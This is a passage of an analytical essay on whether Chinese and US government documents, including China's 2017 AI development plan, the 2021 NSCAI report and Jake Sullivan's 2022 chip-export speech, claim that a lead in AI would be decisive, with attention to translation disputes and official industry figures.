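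These counts make it very unlikely that the expression is an established code for world dominance, but they are weaker evidence of what Xi meant on one occasion. There is no ideological rival when the expression is used about Hohhot, but Xi's speech compares socialism with capitalism, so "advantage" may well mean advantage over capitalism. Johnston replies that the passage starts from handling China's own affairs well, and that "superior socialism" goes back to Deng Xiaoping, who said in 1987 that it required eliminating poverty first. That seems right about the passage itself. He also allows that internal Party documents might support the State Department's reading, though he knows of none.

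The best reply to Johnston is that mild wording doesn't prove modest aims, since a government that wanted to hide large ambitions would also use it. Correcting the translation removes one piece of evidence for global ambition but doesn't provide evidence against it. Johnston claims only that it is premature to treat the phrase as a definitive statement of strategy, and he allows that better evidence may exist.

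The Center for Strategic Translation's *Advancing Towards the Center of the World Stage* examines a vague slogan that Xi promoted in his 2017 report to the Party Congress. In a commentary explaining the slogan, the state news agency Xinhua wrote that China would "re-ascend to the top of the world" by 2050 and that capitalism and the West could not alone dominate the new order. The English comes from Xinhua itself, so no translator has exaggerated it. The commentary carries less authority than Xi's report and does not mention AI, but it is better evidence of a wish for high global rank than the three phrases are.

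Context can also make mild words look more hostile. In May 2026 a think tank under China's Ministry of State Security described relations with the United States as a "strategic stalemate". War on the Rocks' *Lost in Translation* traces this to Mao's 1938 lectures on protracted war, in which stalemate is the second phase, when the weaker side prepares a counteroffensive. The article argues that a Chinese policy reader can understand the term only this way. That may be true, but a similar claim failed in the State Department's case. Johnston's method of counting a term's other uses would be a good way to check this one.

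### When the official English is milder

The Chinese government's own translations are not always a reliable guide to the Chinese text. Sabine Mokry's *What's Lost in Translation* compares Chinese passages on the government's world view, goals and means with the official English in 91 foreign policy speeches and documents from 2013 to 2019. More than half of the statements differ from their English versions. Mokry sorts the differences into minor ones, differences of degree (the same meaning, stronger or weaker) and substantive ones, where the meaning changes. Almost half of the statements have at least one substantive difference or difference of degree.

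By her count, 91% of the substantive differences and 68% of the differences of degree change the intentions China signals. In 70% of the substantive cases, the Chinese version shows more ambition to depart from existing international rules. In the Chinese text of the 2017 Party Congress report, for example, the government intends to accelerate the transformation of global governance, whereas in the English text it has encouraged the system's evolution.

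Mokry's result weakens one part of Johnston's case. He cites official English versions, including one of a Party Congress report, as evidence that 优势 means "advantage". But Mokry found differences between the Chinese and English versions of every Party Congress report she examined, so an official translator's choice of a mild word is weak evidence of what the original means. Johnston's arguments from grammar and Chinese usage don't depend on the translations.

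US Secretary of State Marco Rubio says that Beijing's English translations are "never right" and urges colleagues to read the Chinese, according to SCMP's *'Never right'* (2025). His advice is sounder than his claim, since nearly half of Mokry's statements showed no difference in the passages she compared. MultiLingual's *Beijing English Translations Spark Diplomatic Debate* reports her view that the English preserves the core policy objectives. Not every difference is deliberate, either. *'Translators and traitors'*, from the University of Technology Sydney, attributes some to uneven quality and others to the different audiences for the two versions.

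The government's English notice on the 2017 AI plan fits Mokry's pattern. It uses the modest phrase "global innovation center" and omits both the "world-leading" grade and 制高点. The notice is a short summary that had to leave out a great deal, though it does mention the use of AI in military command and equipment. Still, someone who read only this notice would underestimate the plan, while someone who read only the European Chamber's summary would overestimate it.

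Mokry found that readers who don't know Chinese can catch most such gaps with machine translation. Google Translate revealed 94.7% of the substantive differences and DeepL 97.4%. The only difference both missed was in a 2019 policy paper, which calls China a 大国 ("great power") in Chinese but only "a country" in the official English. Machine translation helps less with the 2030 target, because the Chinese has no article and the software also has to choose between "a" and "the".

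## China's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan

In the plan's first chapter, the State Council explained why AI deserved a national plan. It began with the technology, writing that larger data sets, faster computers and the mobile internet had brought AI to a new stage after sixty years of research. At this stage, it wrote, advances in one field were setting off advances in others.

The New Generation AI Development Plan says AI had become a "new focus of international competition" because the major developed countries were treating it as a strategy for competitiveness and security and were rushing out plans. It adds that China's security situation had grown more complex, so China had to plan too. The argument rests on what other countries were doing. The plan doesn't describe what would happen to a country that fell behind, and it never mentions the United States.

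China's growth had slowed to what officials called a "new normal". According to the plan, AI would give it fresh momentum by changing how companies make, distribute and sell things. In DigiChina's translation, AI could bring a new growth cycle lasting a decade "or even decades".

The plan also calls for AI to help the state govern. It proposes using AI to improve public services, including hospitals, schools and pensions for an ageing population. It also proposes surveillance systems that would give early warning of threats to infrastructure and public order, and track changes in "group cognition" and psychology. It says AI will play an "irreplaceable role" in maintaining social stability. This is the plan's strongest claim about what AI would do for the state, and it concerns domestic disorder.

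The New Generation AI Development Plan also lists the harms expected from AI, which are lost jobs, invasions of privacy, and problems for law, ethics and international norms. It calls on officials to guard against these in advance.

According to the plan, China already ranked second in the world for AI papers and patents and had plenty of data and a huge domestic market. But it had large gaps in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, trailed developed countries in materials and software, lacked major original results, and had far too few top researchers. The plan's first group of tasks therefore deals with theory, shared technology and training.

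### Three steps to 2030

| By | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the world advanced level | Over 150 billion yuan (RMB) | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications world-leading | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications world-leading overall | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

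To meet the plan's targets, the core AI industry would have to grow by about 22% a year from 2020 to 2025 and by 20% a year after that. These rates would not be extraordinary for a young digital industry.

The 2017 plan's technology goal for 2020 was much the same as one that an earlier three-year programme had set for 2018. That programme, drawn up under the State Council's "Internet Plus" policy, aimed to bring Chinese AI technology and industry into step with international levels.

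The plan sets its industry targets in yuan, so China could build a trillion-yuan industry and still rank behind a country with a larger one. The State Council did not set a figure for public spending. It told officials to make full use of existing funds and left most of the investment to the market.

### What the strongest sentences claim

The plan's 2030 goal is for China to be among the world leaders in AI as a whole, or to be the leader, depending on the translation. The stated payoff is modest, since world-leading AI is to lay "an important foundation" for China to become a leading innovative country and an economic power, alongside other contributors to national strength. Elsewhere, the plan describes AI as supporting the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation". It doesn't specify how long the lead would last.

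The New Generation AI Development Plan seems to apply "first-mover advantage" only to "key frontier domains", where it calls for early positions and long-term funding. It gives no reason to think that latecomers couldn't catch up, and such a claim would have been odd because China was itself a latecomer.

The sentence on "strategic initiative" is the most combative. It calls for China to hold the initiative in a new stage of international competition, and thereby gain a new competitive advantage, open up room for development and protect national security. It does not specify a rank. The advantage it describes is close to "competitive advantage", the weakest of the five English terms, and "new stage" suggests that the competition continues.

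On defence, the DigiChina text calls for AI to "elevate national defense strength". A short section on civil-military integration says AI should support command decisions, war-gaming and equipment, and civilian researchers should join defence projects. The stated aim is a stronger military, with no comparison to any other country's. We should not read too much into this restraint, because the State Council does not command China's armed forces, which answer to the Party's Central Military Commission. A theory of how AI wins wars would belong in military documents, many of them secret.

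The rest of the plan, including the boxes of research topics, contains no claim that a lead in AI would be decisive or permanent. The word "decisive" appears once in the English translation, where it describes the stage China had reached in building a "moderately prosperous society".

通用人工智能, the usual Chinese term for AGI, appears once in the State Council's plan, in a list of research topics that includes mathematical models of general AI. DigiChina translated it as "common AI", so English readers are likely to miss it. The State Council also calls for combined human-machine systems whose learning and thinking "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". Nick Bostrom's argument for a decisive advantage starts from machines of about this ability. The Chinese planners had such machines at least vaguely in view but wrote nothing about how they would affect the balance of power. This makes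 the absence more informative, although a line in a list of topics is thin evidence of what senior leaders had thought through.

The plan's passages on foreign cooperation are weaker evidence against a belief in a decisive lead than they seem. The plan invites foreign companies to open research centres in China, promotes open-source software and calls for joint international standards. A government that expected a narrow lead to be decisive would presumably guard its knowledge more closely. But China was behind in 2017 and stood to learn more than it gave away, so openness would also have suited a government that meant to catch up first and restrict cooperation later.

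### How the translators read it

The translators published their own analysis with the text, and they disagreed about what to emphasize. In the first part of that brief, Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at the Leiden Asia Centre, described a planning tradition in which the Party first identifies the main tension of the period and then derives smaller problems from it. In 2017 that tension was between people's material needs and the country's lagging productivity, and on this reading AI is another tool for addressing a long-standing problem.

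Creemers called the plan "not a moonshot" because it lacked the single clear goal of the American programme to land someone on the Moon. He thought the State Council had written something closer to a wish list, with little on how to achieve it, and had included some phrases only to placate parts of the bureaucracy whose consent the drafters needed. He also warned against seeing the plan merely as a ploy for world domination, because Chinese officials were mostly looking at domestic problems such as healthcare costs, big-city traffic and unaccountable civil servants. Military modernisation was one goal among several. He still expected real money and political effort to follow.

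Paul Triolo, then at the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Graham Webster of Yale Law School asked what it could mean for one nation to lead in AI as a whole. Different applications need different data, much of it specific to one language or place. A Chinese company might build the world's best language software for Chinese users and still be unable to sell it in other languages, and a self-driving car needs detailed local maps. Triolo and Webster added that any effort broad enough to lead everywhere would have to cross borders.

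The language example is weaker now that large language models handle many languages at once. Qazinform's *China's AI industry hits 1.2 tln yuan in 2025, says minister* reports that China's industry minister said Chinese open-source models ranked first in global downloads in 2025. The more general point still holds, since a country that leads in chatbots can trail in chips or driverless cars. Triolo and Webster also noted that the plan stood to benefit the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence. The plan tied AI to almost every programme the ministry ran, and some of its ambitious language may have been meant to show the ministry's importance.

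Elsa Kania put much more weight on rank and military power. She wrote that the Chinese leadership saw AI innovation as a core part of international competition and that China might lead the new AI revolution, "potentially surpassing the United States in the process". She expected the Chinese armed forces to use civilian advances for "intelligentized" warfare, potentially changing the paradigms of military power. Her forecast comes closer to a claim of decisive advantage than anything the State Council wrote. The State Council also wrote of changing paradigms, but it meant paradigms of AI research. Kania also noted gaps in Chinese theory, chips and talent, and cautioned that moving breakthroughs between civilian and military use would not be straightforward.

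Kania and Creemers can both be right, because a government may want AI mainly for hospitals and factories and also want a much stronger army. The plan's table of contents fits Creemers's reading better, with long sections on the economy and society and one short section on civil-military integration. But length is a crude measure of priority, and Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, reported that three military organisations had seats in the office that implements the plan.

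Triolo and Goodrich mainly argued that the government was taking advantage of a trend that private companies had started. In November 2017 officials named a "national team" of four companies and gave each a field: smart cities for Alibaba, medical imaging for Tencent, autonomous vehicles for Baidu and voice recognition for iFlytek. None of these initiatives was new. Triolo and Goodrich called reports that China had already surpassed the United States "unfounded", and put Chinese graphics processors and reprogrammable chips about a decade behind the leaders. They also recalled that earlier national pushes on "big data" and the "internet of things" had petered out. In their table of policy documents, however, they summarized the plan as a roadmap for China "to dominate" the AI sector globally by 2030, though nothing else in their analysis supports that word.

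### What Chinese officials heard

The government first explained the plan to the public in terms of economic strategy. Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017) quoted Wang Zhigang, vice minister of science and technology, who called the plan a major step towards innovation-driven development and making China a global leader in science and technology.

The industry ministry's three-year plan of December 2017 set targets for chips, speech and translation. It also called for face recognition to identify people correctly more than 90% of the time in complex moving scenes, and for digital workshops to cut their operating costs by 20%. None of its numerical targets concerns weapons. In DigiChina's translation, the plan promises "an international competitive advantage in several key areas" by 2020. An official following the plan would have understood AI leadership to mean selling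 better products and running better factories.

In autumn 2018, Tan Tieniu, a computer-vision researcher and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, used more dramatic language in one sentence of a lecture to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. In DigiChina's translation, his passage on international competition opens with "In the future, whoever leads in AI will be the ruler of the world." The sentence appears there in quotation marks, without a speaker's name, and closely resembles a remark Vladimir Putin made to Russian students a year earlier.

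Taken literally, this is a claim of decisive advantage over everyone, and Tan, one of China's leading AI scientists, said it to senior Chinese legislators. But he did not develop the point. He went straight on to list European, French and Japanese AI programmes and the military plans of the United States and Russia.

His advice fits a long and ordinary competition much better. He told the legislators that general AI was still in its starting phase and that AI would take a long time to change traditional industries. Local governments and investors had rushed into the field after a computer program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and he warned of a bubble. By his figures, American researchers had published 1,325 high-quality papers on frontier topics and Chinese researchers 248, and the United States had more than 850,000 AI professionals while China had just over 50,000. No Chinese company,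 he said, was among the top ten makers of AI chips.

Tan recommended patience, basic research and realistic goals, even though he believed that the leader in AI would rule the world and that China was this far behind. After the US government banned sales of American components to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018, he argued that China urgently had to control its own core technology. He ended by urging the country to "run at top speed", so his audience could have come away feeling either patient or urgent.

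### The targets in 2026

By official figures, China met the plan's 2030 target for the core AI industry five years early. Li Lecheng, the industry minister, valued the industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is three times the plan's target for 2025.

China's core AI industry had probably passed the 400 billion yuan mark by 2024. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025) put the capital's core AI industry at nearly 350 billion yuan in 2024 and called this half of the national total, which implies a total of about 700 billion. Tang (2026), in *China's AI industry scale exceeds $167 billion in 2025, up 40%*, reports the growth rate from a research institute under the ministry, which implies about 860 billion for 2024. A comparable official total for 2020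 is hard to find, so it is harder to judge whether China met the 150 billion target.

The gap between 700 and 860 billion suggests that officials don't all count the same things. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026) reports more than 550 billion yuan for that city alone. If Beijing still had half the national industry in 2025, the two cities together would account for about 96% of it, leaving almost nothing for Guangdong, where Huawei and Tencent are based. Shanghai probably uses a broader definition. The State Council set its targets before there was an agreed way to measure them. The industry ministry's plan of December 2017 still listed an AI statistics system among the things to establish.

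The national total also includes much more than the model development that most people associate with the AI race. In the institute's figures, applications make up 55% of the industry, infrastructure 38%, and models and their software frameworks 7%, or roughly 84 billion yuan. This last segment nearly tripled in a year.

The goal of having "some" world-leading technologies and applications by 2025 was almost impossible to miss, because in 2017 the State Council already rated Chinese speech and image recognition as world-leading. The best new evidence that China met the goal is the minister's claim about open-source downloads. According to Qazinform, he also said that Chinese companies unveiled more than 300 types of humanoid robot in 2025, over half the world total. Downloads and product launches are signs of wide use and active companies, but they don't establish that the technology is the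 best available.

The goal of major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025 is as hard to check as the 2020 goal of being "in step", and the figures that ministers announce mostly measure the industry's size. Officials have been less triumphant about the weaknesses that the drafters admitted in 2017. Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) reports that the industry ministry is still seeking breakthroughs in high-end chips and underlying algorithms.

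## The 2021 Commission report and the US orders before it

Nineteen months after China's State Council issued its plan, President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, which directed federal agencies to preserve American leadership in AI. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he stated as fact that the United States was "the world leader" in AI research and deployment. The State Council had written for a country that was behind, but Trump believed his was ahead, so his verbs are "maintain", "sustain" and "protect".

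### What leadership meant in 2019 and 2020

Trump argued mainly that staying ahead in AI would help keep the United States secure and prosperous, and would let it shape AI's development worldwide to suit American values. He called this leadership "of paramount importance", a phrase that conveys its priority but doesn't specify what a leader could do to a rival.

He wrote of "strategic competitors and adversarial nations" that might try to acquire American technology, but did not name China. He ordered a plan within 120 days, possibly classified, to protect the US "advantage". He also directed agencies that funded research to treat AI as a priority in their budgets, but the order came with no new money.

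The Pentagon released a summary of its first AI strategy the next day. According to FedScoop (2019), Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan had approved the classified version in June 2018, before Trump's order. The Pentagon was blunter than Trump about rivals, naming China and Russia and writing that their military investments in AI threatened to erode American advantages and destabilise the international order. It said the United States and its allies therefore had to adopt AI to "prevail on future battlefields".

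The department used the strong word "prevail" to say that its forces could not win without AI, not that they would win by having better AI than anyone else. Radios and trucks could be just as necessary to winning, since every serious army needs them, but they no longer give anyone a decisive advantage. The consequences that the department expected from failing to adopt AI were also mostly gradual: outdated equipment, weaker alliances, less access to foreign markets and a lower standard of living.

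Much of the summary concerns routine work, such as predicting when parts of an F-16 or a Bradley fighting vehicle will fail. The department also promised to contribute data and research to open-source projects and to share its safety procedures with other nations. This openness is better evidence against belief in a decisive lead than China's was in 2017, because the United States was ahead and had more to give away. The classified strategy may include less sharing.

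Journalists used stronger words than the officials had. Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* (2019) called Trump's order a plan to "retain dominance" in AI, although the order doesn't contain the word "dominance". It also reported that the Pentagon had described Chinese intelligent weapons as an "existential threat" to the international order.

Congress put the aim of US leadership in AI into law with the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which it passed as part of the annual defence authorisation bill. Trump vetoed the bill for reasons unrelated to AI. Congress overrode the veto by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate, according to LexBlog. White House staff afterwards praised Congress for writing many of the administration's AI policies into law.

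The act appears in the United States Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020). Its first purpose is to ensure "continued United States leadership" in AI research and development, and its second is to lead the world in "trustworthy" AI systems. Its other purposes are to prepare workers for AI and to coordinate research across civilian, military and intelligence agencies. Congress did not explain in these purposes what leadership would bring. It also set up an advisory committee and gave it 13 topics, one of which includes "progress toward artificial general intelligence". The act doesn't define the term or connect it with national power, so AGI is one research topic on a list, much as it is in China's 2017 plan.

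### A race unlike the space race

The Commission delivered its report two months after the act became law. NSCAI's *Chapter 9*, a web summary, says the government "champions AI leadership in speeches and memorandums" but puts few resources behind it. By the Commission's figures, federal spending on research of all kinds fell from over 2% of GDP in the 1970s to 0.7% in 2018.

The commissioners were also less confident than Trump had been about the American lead. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, called China a peer in many areas of AI and the leader in some applications. The commissioners thought China had a reasonable chance of becoming the leading centre of AI innovation within ten years.

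In the executive summary, NSCAI went further and claimed to "know" that China was determined to surpass the United States. China's 2017 plan doesn't mention the United States, and its 2030 goal may mean only that China should be among the leaders. The commissioners may have had better, secret evidence, but judging from the public text, their claim is an inference, though not an unreasonable one.

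Schmidt and Work's central sentence about the race is in the letter, where they wrote that America "must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China". The relative clause limits the claim to one kind of AI competition. They had just described another kind, over goals such as discovering vaccines, in which they wanted the United States to "race together with partners". They also called AI "part of a broader global technology competition".

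At the start of the executive summary, the commissioners rejected three historical comparisons for AI. They wrote that AI is not a single breakthrough like the stealth bomber, and that the race for "AI supremacy" is "not like the space race to the moon". They thought that even electricity, the usual example of a technology with uses everywhere, was not comparable, but they borrowed Thomas Edison's description of it as "a field of fields" whose secrets would "reorganize the life of the world".

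The Commission seems to have wanted two things from Edison, which may explain the apparent contradiction. One was his modesty, since he thought he had discovered very little of what was possible. The other was his idea of a field that changes all the others. The Commission did not explain why the space race was a poor comparison, but the reason is probably that the race to the Moon had one destination, and everyone could see who had won when American astronauts landed in July 1969. It is harder to name a winner in a field of fields, because a country might be first in medical imaging and third in translation, and the order might change the next year.

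The introduction to the web edition of NSCAI's *The Final Report* likewise describes AI as a "constellation of technologies" that depends on talent, data, hardware, algorithms, applications and integration. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster had made a similar point about China's plan in 2017, when they asked what it could mean for one nation to lead in AI as a whole.

The comparison suggests that a decisive lead is unlikely, because a contest without a finish line is hard to win permanently. But a field that reorganises the world could still give its leader enormous power, and the commissioners did not conclude that a decisive lead was unlikely. They also kept talking about winning. Four years later, the White House compared AI to the space race in its Action Plan, a comparison the commissioners had rejected.

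### What the Commission wanted to win

The report's slogan is to "win the AI era". Its recommendations show that the commissioners meant making progress in at least five areas, and success is much easier to measure in some of these than in others.

The first was military readiness. By 2025, the Pentagon was to have the foundations for using AI widely, including shared digital infrastructure, a trained workforce and faster purchasing. It was also to be "AI-ready" by then, with new ways of fighting and a joint network to support them. This standard does not depend on what China does. The commissioners warned that the foundations would not be enough, since forces with good technology but poor ideas about how to use it would still be at a disadvantage.

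The commission wanted the United States to stay "at least two generations ahead of China" in advanced microelectronics and to have several sources of the most advanced chips on its own soil. A generation is a step to a finer manufacturing process. New ones have usually arrived every two or three years in recent decades, so this meant a lead of perhaps five years. Defense Daily quotes the full report as calling the two-generation lead an "explicit objective" for "regaining" leadership.

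"Regaining" and "stay" fit together awkwardly. Schmidt and Work admitted that the United States no longer made the world's most sophisticated chips. They wrote that a single plant, separated from China by only 110 miles of water, made the vast majority of them. The plant was in Taiwan, which they did not name. American companies were still strong in chip design and manufacturing equipment, but much of the lead over China was Taiwan's.

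The two-generation aim is the report's clearest statement of how large a lead the commissioners thought sufficient. Under this aim, China would keep improving and the United States would have to keep advancing to preserve the gap. Companies usually think about competitors this way, which is different from expecting to end the contest. In 2022 the Biden administration abandoned the standard and sought the largest lead possible.

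Schmidt and Work estimated that reviving American chip-making would cost "perhaps $35 billion". They compared this with the estimated $2.5 billion that a recent chip shortage had cost one American carmaker. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members stood to receive much of the money, welcomed the proposal in *AI Commission Calls for Federal Investments in Semiconductor Manufacturing and Research*. According to the association, the $35 billion covered research as well as manufacturing, and the Commission also wanted an investment tax credit.

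The chairs asked for $40 billion for AI research and called it "a modest down payment". The executive summary instead recommends doubling non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reaches $32 billion in 2026, which implies about $2 billion in 2022 and a five-year total of $62 billion. The $40 billion presumably covers a shorter period or a narrower set of programmes. The chairs expected federal spending to reach "hundreds of billions" in the coming years. They cited the interstate highway system as a precedent, to which President Eisenhower and Congress committed $10 billion in 1956 ($96 billion in 2021 dollars).

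On talent, the commissioners wanted an academy to train digital experts for government, a civilian reserve of technologists, thousands of university fellowships and easier immigration for skilled workers. Schmidt and Work called the shortage of people the government's "most conspicuous AI deficit". Competition for talent is unusual in that a researcher who moves from Beijing to Boston weakens one side and strengthens the other. Easier immigration conflicted with the commissioners' call for stricter visa vetting, which was meant to stop foreign governments from acquiring American research.

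Standards and values are the hardest to score. The Commission proposed a coalition of allied states to defend the integrity of international technical standards and promote technology that suits democracies. Schmidt and Work wrote that the AI competition was "also a values competition" and called China's domestic use of AI a "chilling precedent", but they set no target for winning the values competition. The idea that the leader in AI will shape how the world uses it was already in Trump's order, and it is one of the few benefits of leading on which the order and the report clearly agree.

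The commissioners also wanted the United States to lead in seven other technologies, including biotechnology, quantum computing and energy storage. They wrote that leadership in AI was "necessary but not sufficient" for overall technological leadership. In *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, welcomed the report as the start of a national strategy for technology in general.

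### The strongest military sentences

Three passages in the executive summary come closest to claiming a decisive advantage. The table compares their claims about rank, scope, payoff and durability.

| Passage | Rank | Scope | Payoff | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US forces' "competitive military-technical advantage could be lost within the next decade" | Ahead of rivals | Military technology | A "competitive" advantage | At risk within ten years |
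| Facing AI-equipped adversaries without AI is "an invitation to disaster" | None | Defence against cyberattacks, disinformation, drones and missiles | Being able to keep up | Not stated |
| Advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages" | First | AI in general | "Significant" advantages, not specified | A lead may grow |

The commissioners wrote that the United States had been ahead militarily since the Second World War, and warned that it could fall behind within ten years if it was slow to adopt AI. Their warning implies that military leads don't last. If a lead that old can disappear so quickly, a new Chinese lead presumably could too, unless AI makes leads last longer than they used to, which the commissioners did not argue.

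The report's more alarming phrase, "an invitation to disaster", is about a country without AI facing one that has it. Human operators would be too slow to stop a drone swarm or a cyberattack directed by machines. This is a good argument for buying AI defences, but it doesn't explain what happens when both sides have them and one side's are somewhat better. The Pentagon's 2018 strategy didn't explain this either.

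The passage on first movers is the most interesting of the three. If advances build on themselves, a small lead could become a large one, and Nick Bostrom's argument for a decisive advantage begins in much the same way. But the commissioners called the advantage only "significant", and they did not say how large it would become or whether a rival could catch up. They also gave the idea little weight. Four of them testified to Congress eleven days after submitting the report, and *Joint Written Testimony* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021) repeated most of the executive summary nearly word for word but omitted the line about first movers.

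Other facts in the report suggest that a lead would be hard to keep. Schmidt and Work described AI as "often open-source, and diffusing rapidly", and they expected criminals and terrorists to combine AI software with commercial drones. But they also worried that only a few big companies and powerful states would be able to afford the biggest breakthroughs. Both may well be true, with the newest systems scarce and the previous year's widely available.

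The executive summary, the chairs' letter, the web summary of Chapter 9 and the testimony don't mention AGI or claim that a lead could become irreversible. The commissioners used these texts to make their case to politicians, so such a claim would naturally have appeared there. They surely knew the term AGI, since several were leading computer scientists or technology executives and Congress had just used it in a statute. Their public case for spending so much money didn't depend on AGI, which they may have thought too distant or too strange for legislators.

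Reading every word of the report this closely would be a mistake. In their testimony, the four commissioners wrote on one page that America must "win in the AI era" and on another that it must "win the AI era," apparently without noticing the difference. The first phrase expresses a hope of doing well over a long period, while the second could mean defeating everyone else in it.

### Winning without breaking with China

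When the report came out, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected that the Commission had not done enough about the dangers of the government's own AI. ACLU lawyer Patrick Toomey said the report "should have gone further", according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*.

A more basic objection to the language of winning is that if the US government announces that it must win, China has a reason to hurry, and Americans can then cite the hurried Chinese programme as a reason to speed up their own. Safety testing and scientific cooperation are likely to suffer first. A milder version of the argument in *The Manhattan Trap* therefore applies to the Commission, which told the government to "embrace the AI competition".

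The commissioners thought that the competition with China was already under way in the search for data, computing power and skilled people, and that the United States was losing ground by not organising for it. They also wrote that the United States could compete with China "without ending collaborative AI research and severing all technology commerce". Jodi Xu Klein's news report, *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*, led with this point.

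The commissioners opposed abruptly cutting ties with China for practical reasons. Supply chains, research partnerships and investments connected the two countries, and many of these ties were useful to both. Breaking them suddenly could be expensive for Americans, and chip companies that lost their Chinese customers would have less money to spend on staying ahead. The commissioners proposed "targeted disentanglement", meaning separation in a few sectors that matter for security, with tighter export controls on chip-making equipment in coordination with allies.

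The commissioners' rejection of a complete break was less of a concession than it sounds. A month earlier, *Beat China* (2021), from the Office of Senator Tom Cotton, had called for "targeted decoupling" and an "economic long war". If even a report with that title proposed only targeted separation, then few people in Washington were proposing a complete break, and the serious argument was about how many sectors to include.

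The Commission's proposals for talking to China are better evidence of moderation. It wanted a regular high-level dialogue on science and technology, partly to find joint projects on problems such as climate change and disaster relief. It also proposed a separate dialogue on AI weapons and the risk that a crisis escalates. NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) explained that keeping the two dialogues apart would protect the weapons talks from the politics of the wider relationship. The Commission also wanted China and Russia to join the United States in declaring that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

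The commissioners took the dangers of military competition seriously. They rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons as neither feasible nor in the American interest, but accepted that unchecked use could lead to unintended escalation. They had much less to offer on the speed of the race itself. Schmidt and Work wrote approvingly that competition "will speed up innovation", which is what worries the critics. The commissioners wanted to spend money on making AI reliable, mainly because commanders would not use systems they could not trust. The need for trust is a sensible reason to test a system before fielding it, but not to slow down when a rival is close behind.

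Schmidt kept to the middle position after the Commission had finished its work. In April 2022 he wrote a foreword to *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"*, a study of technological separation from China by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Schmidt recalled delivering a "harsh message" to Congress and praised the study as one of the best guides available. Bateman (2022) summarized its advice in *Key Takeaways from "U.S.-China Technological 'Decoupling'"* as investing heavily at home, restricting ties with China in only a few strategic areas of technology, and avoiding "self-destructive decoupling".

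## The largest possible lead: US policy from 2022 to the 2024 memorandum

In March 2021 the Commission wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that a couple of generations was no longer enough. He was speaking at the technology summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt had founded to continue the Commission's work.

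### From a fixed gap to the widest gap

Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, described the old approach to export controls as a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead". He now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in certain foundational technologies, such as advanced logic chips, which process data, and memory chips, which store it.

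Under a sliding scale, the US lets China have better chips as American chips improve. Suppose American companies are making their tenth generation of chips and the government lets China have the eighth. When the Americans reach the twelfth, the government lets China have the tenth, and the gap is still two generations. Under Sullivan's aim, officials have no reason to let China past the eighth, and if they hold it there, the gap grows to four.

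Officials can check whether a two-generation lead exists, but the new aim gives them no point at which to stop, because someone can always propose another restriction that might enlarge the lead. The only limit is the phrase "as possible", which presumably rules out restrictions that allies refuse to join and those that would lose American companies sales they can't afford to lose.

Sullivan wanted a wider gap because of the "foundational nature" of chips, on which much else depends. This explains why a lead in chips is valuable, but not what it would let the leader do to a rival. He did not claim that the wider gap would decide anything, and a country can want the largest possible lead without expecting a lead of any particular size to defeat its rivals.

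Earlier in the speech he had called leadership in three families of technology "a national security imperative". The first was computing, which included AI, chips and quantum systems, and the other two were biotechnology and clean energy. Few people in Washington can have thought that leading in clean energy would let one country prevail over all the others, so the phrase expresses how high a priority these technologies were. He also described a competitor determined to overtake the United States and willing to spend almost without limit, which suggests he expected any lead to need constant defending.

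The most aggressive passage was about Russia. Sullivan claimed that Western export controls had forced Russia to use dishwasher chips in military equipment, and that over time they could "degrade their battlefield capabilities". Russia nevertheless kept fighting in Ukraine for years afterwards.

Specialists noticed the change at once. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, called the speech "a transformational document" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* calls the policy the "Sullivan Doctrine" and pairs the largest possible lead with a second principle, that the government should restrict only a few technologies but do so severely. It says the doctrine "supposedly" governed policy, which seems to imply doubt that officials followed it.

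When Sullivan spoke of the largest possible lead in 2022, he was referring to chips. Later summaries also applied the phrase to AI. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing described Biden's policy as the largest possible lead over China in advanced chips and "fundamentally" in AI. That fairly describes what the administration went on to do, since developers need very large numbers of advanced chips to train the best models.

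### The chip controls and their stated purpose

Three weeks after the speech, on 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department issued the rule that put the new aim into practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covers advanced chips, the equipment for making them, and supercomputers. (The Bureau is the part of the department that runs export controls.) The Bureau of Industry and Security brought the rule into force in three steps over two weeks:

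| Date in October 2022 | What came under control |
|---|---|
| 7 October | Chip-making equipment and related items |
| 12 October | Support from "U.S. persons", meaning American citizens, residents and companies, for certain Chinese chip factories |
| 21 October | Advanced chips and supercomputers |

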